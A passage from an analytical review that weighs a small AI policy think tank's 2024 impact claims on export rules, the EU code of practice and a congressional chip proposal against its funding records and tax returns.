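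The rule cites the research group Epoch in a footnote but does not name Convergence. This doesn't rule out informal advice, since an agency doesn't have to list everyone it consults. A formal comment should be public, because BIS said it would publish all comments except confidential business information. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, also posted its submission online as Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024). The impact review does not give the date or content of Convergence's advice. If "formal consultation" means a comment submitted before the 11 October deadline, it could have affected only the final rule, not the proposed one.

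BIS had still not issued a final rule as of its spring 2025 agenda. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (September 2025) lists it among the rules at the final stage. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, from the law firm Jenner & Block, notes that the executive order behind the rule had been revoked by then. The revocation removed the instruction to write the rule, but BIS may still have had the power to write it, because it had also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry. Any contribution Convergence made had not led to a binding requirement by September 2025.

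### Europe, Paris and Congress

The European claim is potentially the strongest of the four because it is about adoption. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers of widely usable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Convergence Analysis says that the code incorporated specific language from its recommendations on registries. It made this claim in March 2025, before the final code came out later that year, so it must have been describing a draft. The review does not identify the draft or quote the language, so readers can't tell whether that language survived into the final version.

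A general resemblance between the two texts would prove little. As McKernon and colleagues point out, the AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document "the architecture and number of parameters". It also requires evaluations of models that pose systemic risks. A code that explains the Act would cover these subjects whether or not anyone at Convergence had written about them. Matches on more distinctive details, such as the 5% tolerance for training data or the request for the average number of active parameters, would be better evidence. Even if a match were exact, another contributor could have suggested the same thing.

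Convergence Analysis says that the registries report served as a consultation document for the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, and that the summit's consultation report cited it "numerous times". The impact review attributes the consultation report to The Future Society (TFS), a non-profit. Repeated citation would be good evidence that the people compiling the consultation report found the registries proposal useful. But a consultation report collects suggestions for governments to consider, and a government can attend the summit without accepting any of them. The impact review does not connect the citations to any commitment made in Paris.

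The last claim is about Congress. Convergence Analysis says its chip registration paper led to a joint proposal with researchers from the think tanks RAND, the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The proposal reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2024 through Michael McCaul, its Republican chair at the time. The organisation reports that the proposal was "ultimately tabled" (in American usage, set aside), but thought someone might revive it.

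The chip paper came out on 12 April, which left only 18 days for it to lead to a collaboration and for the result to reach the committee. That is possible, but more probably the researchers were already working together from a draft. The review doesn't say whether McCaul introduced a bill or only received a proposal, and it doesn't separate Convergence's contribution from that of its three partners. Getting a chairman's attention is a notable achievement for a team of nine, but it is much less than getting a law passed, and the register did not go ahead.

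The registry idea had other advocates before Convergence took it up, and three larger or better-known organisations backed the chip proposal. This makes it harder to argue that either would have made no progress without Convergence. The organisation may still have made a difference by working out details that others had left vague. Officials who received its advice could say whether it did, for example by identifying a provision they changed because of it, but the impact review includes no such testimony.

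### The awareness programme

The largest product of AI Awareness was DiCarlo's *Building a God*, a 352-page introduction to the history, benefits, risks and ethics of AI. He wrote it in 2024 and it came out in January 2025 (the impact review also gives December 2024), so few people can have read it during the year under review. DiCarlo's podcast, *All Thinks Considered*, had 23 episodes, with guests including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the philosopher Peter Singer and the AI safety researcher Steve Omohundro. The programme also ran two introductory courses on AI ethics with Toronto Metropolitan University.

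Convergence Analysis reports coverage in ten major media outlets and educational platforms, among them Politico, Forbes and CBS. It also mentions that Forbes Books, a publishing imprint, gave the book early coverage, but doesn't make clear whether this is the Forbes on the list. An article by an independent journalist is stronger evidence of public interest than promotion by a publisher.

The most prominent number is 184,000, which the overview describes as "viewers on social platforms" and the detailed account as views on TikTok. The number of viewers was probably lower than the number of views, because one person can watch several clips, or the same clip several times. TikTok may also count a view when someone scrolls past after a few seconds. The newsletter, which people had to choose to receive, had a little over 200 subscriptions.

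All these figures measure exposure. To find out whether the material changed anyone's mind, the organisation could have surveyed people before and after they watched it and compared them with similar people who hadn't seen it. It reports no such survey, but concludes that the year's awareness work "confirmed that the public is curious but widely undereducated" about AI. That may well be true, but view counts can't confirm it because they don't record what viewers already knew.

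## How was the work funded, and which shortfalls did the organisation report?

Convergence Analysis ran its three programmes in 2024 on a budget of $950,000. Of this, $768,000 (81%) went to staff, $77,000 to the Threshold 2030 conference, $25,000 to travel and $80,000 to other costs, including $40,000 to publicise *Building a God* and $15,000 for offices. The organisation raised about $800,000 during the year, so it had to draw roughly $150,000 from savings.

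### Who paid in 2024

The sources in the review add up to $794,000:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments that earlier funders fulfilled | $300,000 | 38% |
| Future of Life Institute, call for proposals on power concentration | $280,000 | 35% |
| Future of Life Institute, for Threshold 2030 | $77,000 | 10% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $87,000 | 11% |
| New individual donors | $50,000 | 6% |

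The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supplied 45% of the total and 72% of the new money, which excludes earlier commitments. Without FLI, Convergence would have raised $137,000 in new money, less than two months' budget. The review does not name the funders behind the earlier commitments, so the true shares of FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be higher.

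The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants to projects on humanity's long-term survival, and the investor Jaan Tallinn pays for many of the grants. Some of the money has also come from FLI, which Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists with Tallinn as a funder of that year's second round. In each round, a panel of "recommenders" estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and software turns their estimates into proposed grants.

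The review's figure of $87,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) looks $20,000 too high. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $67,000 for AI Clarity and, in brackets, $20,000 for a Speculation Grant, an advance that SFF pays before a round ends. The review's figure equals the sum of the two. But the round's total for recommended grants includes advances that SFF had already paid, so the $67,000 probably includes the $20,000. If so, SFF's share falls to about 9%.

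The 2024 round is also the closest thing to an outside assessment of the scenario programme. The six recommenders on SFF's main panel gave it nothing. A three-member panel concerned with freedom gave $48,000, and the remaining $19,000 came from a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's views. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) shows how the recommenders would have spent a larger budget. It lists zero for Convergence from an extra $5 million and $70,000 from an extra $10 million. The zero may stand for a small sum, because SFF left out minor amounts. The recommenders evidently thought the programme worth some support but ranked many other groups ahead of it.

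### Earlier grants from the same fund

SFF's support goes back to at least the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). The name AI Clarity is also older than the relaunch, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $103,000 for "Project AI Clarity". These are the grants that SFF recommended to Convergence, or to other projects through it, up to 2024:

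| SFF round | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2020 | Modeling Cooperation | $74,000 |
| First half of 2021 | Project AI Clarity | $103,000 |
| | Convergence itself | $13,000 |
| Second half of 2021 | Modeling Cooperation | $83,000 |
| | Research on AI and international relations | $34,000 |
| First half of 2022 | Consequence Foundries | $168,000 |
| Second half of 2022 | Modeling Cooperation | $83,000 |
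| First half of 2023 | None | – |
| Second half of 2023 | Technologies for Pandemic Defense | $86,000 |
| 2024 | AI Clarity | $67,000 |

SFF's grants total $711,000, but only $183,000 was clearly for Convergence's own work. For most of the rest, Convergence was the "receiving charity", the registered body that accepts a grant on behalf of a project.

### What the tax returns add

US tax-exempt organisations file an annual financial return, Form 990, with the tax authority. Siviq, a website that republishes the data from these returns, has Convergence's for both 2023 and 2024:

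| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $336,147 | $964,890 |
| Total expenses | $667,844 | $978,010 |
| – existential risk strategy | $284,517 | $701,434 |
| – modelling AI cooperation | $113,591 | $28,628 |
| – pandemic defence | $86,446 | $26,630 |
| – management | $183,290 | $221,318 |
| Cash at the end of the year | $691,704 | $422,437 |

These totals need not match the review's, because the return covers everything that passed through the charity. In 2024 the cooperation and pandemic projects together cost $55,258, exactly the amount the return lists elsewhere as "sponsee fees", so they were sponsored projects, separate from the institute's own programmes. Both therefore continued that year on a much smaller scale, although Convergence's public programmes no longer covered their subjects. The windfall-clause draft also came from a sponsored project, and the institute's own staff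 may not have produced it.

Without the sponsored projects, expenses in 2024 were $922,752, within 3% of the budget in the review. The same subtraction for 2023 leaves $467,807, so spending on the institute itself roughly doubled in the year of the relaunch. (Some of the management costs may have been for the sponsored projects, which would change these figures a little.)

Revenue is harder to reconcile, because the return shows about $165,000 more than the review. Part of the difference could be SFF's $86,000 grant for pandemic defence. SFF recommended it in late 2023, but Convergence records income when the cash arrives, so the money may have counted towards 2024. Convergence may have left it out of the review because it was for a sponsored project.

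The returns are more reliable for totals than for details. The 2024 return lists nothing under conferences, although Threshold 2030 took place that October. It also repeats the previous year's account of the cooperation project almost word for word, including the "early draft" on windfall clauses, so it is poor evidence of what the project did in 2024. Neither return records any employees or pay for officers, though three officers worked 40 hours a week in both years. Convergence presumably hired its team as contractors, because its largest expense in 2024 was $661,173 in "team fees". No outside accountant audited or reviewed the accounts in either year, which is common for a charity of this size.

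### Did the money really run out in June 2025?

In March 2025 Convergence Analysis told donors that its funding would run out in June. Its budget for the year was $875,000, with 94% of it for staff. At about $72,900 a month, the $422,437 it had in cash at the end of 2024 would last 5.8 months, until late June.

But the review reports $200,000 in new individual donations in January and February. With that money, the cash would last about eight and a half months, until mid-September. Perhaps the donors had promised the money but not yet paid it, or had given it for a particular purpose. Some of the cash may also have belonged to the sponsored projects, so Convergence could not have spent it on its own staff.

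The second, larger puzzle is the charity's cash, which fell by $269,267 during 2024 although the charity spent only $13,120 more than it received. The return lists the remaining $256,147 as "other assets", a catch-all line that could cover anything from a balance with a payment company to money advanced to someone else. If Convergence could have spent all of this and the new donations, it had $878,584 for 2025, slightly more than that year's budget.

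Donor restrictions might explain the difference. According to Siviq, donors had restricted $589,253 of the charity's $691,704 to particular uses at the end of 2023. A year later, the tax return lists the entire balance of $678,584 as unrestricted. Either the restrictions had ended or the person who filled in the form didn't separate the two kinds of money. The published figures don't show which, so the June date remains unexplained. They aren't evidence that the appeal was misleading, because the organisation would have known about commitments that a tax return doesn't show.

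### What the organisation asked for

Convergence Analysis wanted $440,000 to reach the end of 2025 and another $440,000 for a six-month reserve. Together these make up the lowest of its three funding scenarios:

| | Amount | New staff | Money lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base** | $880,000 | 0 | July 2026 |
| **Moderate growth** | $1,850,000 | 5 | January 2027 |
| **Strategic growth** | $4,150,000 | 11 | January 2028 |

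The cost assumptions in the growth scenarios look optimistic. Existing staff cost about $92,000 each in the 2025 budget, but if the rest of that budget stayed the same, either scenario would leave a little over $70,000 a year for each new person. Hiring gradually would explain the gap. If all eleven people in the largest scenario started at once and cost as much as the existing team, the money would last about 26 months instead of 30.

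The requests were also ambitious compared with what the charity had raised before. It received $2.53 million in contributions from 2020 to 2024, including sponsored projects, and the largest request was for more than one and a half times that amount. Its income had been erratic, falling from $809,396 in 2021 to $251,000 in 2022, so it had good reason to want a reserve. The base request was the most realistic of the three.

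### The shortfalls in the review

The review gives no systematic account of mistakes, so readers have to piece together the shortfalls, mostly from the fundraising appeal, where they appear as unfilled jobs that a donor could fund.

The most serious shortfall was dependence on a few funders. Convergence Analysis wanted a fundraising specialist to find money beyond the "traditional x-risk/EA" sources, and expected the specialist to raise more than the post cost. Its tax returns support this account, as they record no spending on fundraising in 2023 or 2024. Researchers and managers must have raised funds alongside their own jobs, which was the other reason the organisation gave for wanting a specialist.

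Convergence also lacked a communications specialist. This was a gap in its plan, because the theory of change behind the relaunch depended on spreading information widely and precisely. The review presents filling the role as a chance to "amplify" research that the team already produced efficiently. The proposed communications director was meant to ensure that findings influenced "key decision-makers", the audience on which the policy claims depended.

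The organisation described its operations team as very small and thought one more hire would free up working time for everyone. It also wanted to double its research staff to cover neglected subjects in greater depth.

More money would in principle fix these problems, with one exception. Convergence Analysis says in a single sentence that it is "improving project prioritisation, outreach, and efficiency" in 2025, which implies that it could have chosen its projects better in 2024. It doesn't say which ones it would have dropped or how it would choose in future, though the missing scenario reports would have been an obvious example to discuss. It admits that the chip registry proposal was tabled but draws no lesson from it.

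The organisation raised a more fundamental doubt in its plans for 2025, under the heading "AGI is Near". It wrote that if AGI arrived within five years, academic research, advocacy and ordinary think tank work might no longer be effective. Most of its work in 2024 was of these kinds. Yet in the conclusion it promised to build on "our proven research model", and its largest funding scenario would have more than doubled the team that used this model. Both positions can hold if the model works well until AGI is close, but a donor deciding whether to fund 30 months of work would want to know when the organisation expected to change course. At the time, it had only begun exploratory research on the question.

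### After March 2025

The charity continued to exist as a legal entity after its June deadline, or at least the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected it to. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $66,000 for Modeling Cooperation, with Convergence Analysis as the receiving charity. Of this, $26,000 was a matching pledge, which SFF would pay only if the project raised the same amount elsewhere by 30 September 2026.

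SFF's announcement lists no funding for Convergence's own programmes, although the total recommended funding rose to $34.33 million from $19.01 million in the previous round. SFF recommended $750,000 for Metaculus, Convergence's partner for Threshold 2030, and $572,000 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a partner on the chip proposal. SFF doesn't publish the names of unsuccessful applicants, so it is unclear whether Convergence applied. The list may also be incomplete, because SFF publishes most but not all of its recommendations and sometimes adds others later.

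If SFF did give the institute nothing that year, the loss would have been modest, because SFF's 2024 grant covered less than a tenth of the budget. FLI's money mattered far more. The grant to Modeling Cooperation is not evidence that the team of nine stayed together, because a charity can keep receiving money for a sponsored project after its own research has stopped. Cheng's AGI Social Contract essay isn't evidence of this either, because it came out in April 2025, before the money was due to run out. The 2025 tax return would show whether the institute kept spending on its own research in the second half of that year, but not whether it was still active in late 2026.
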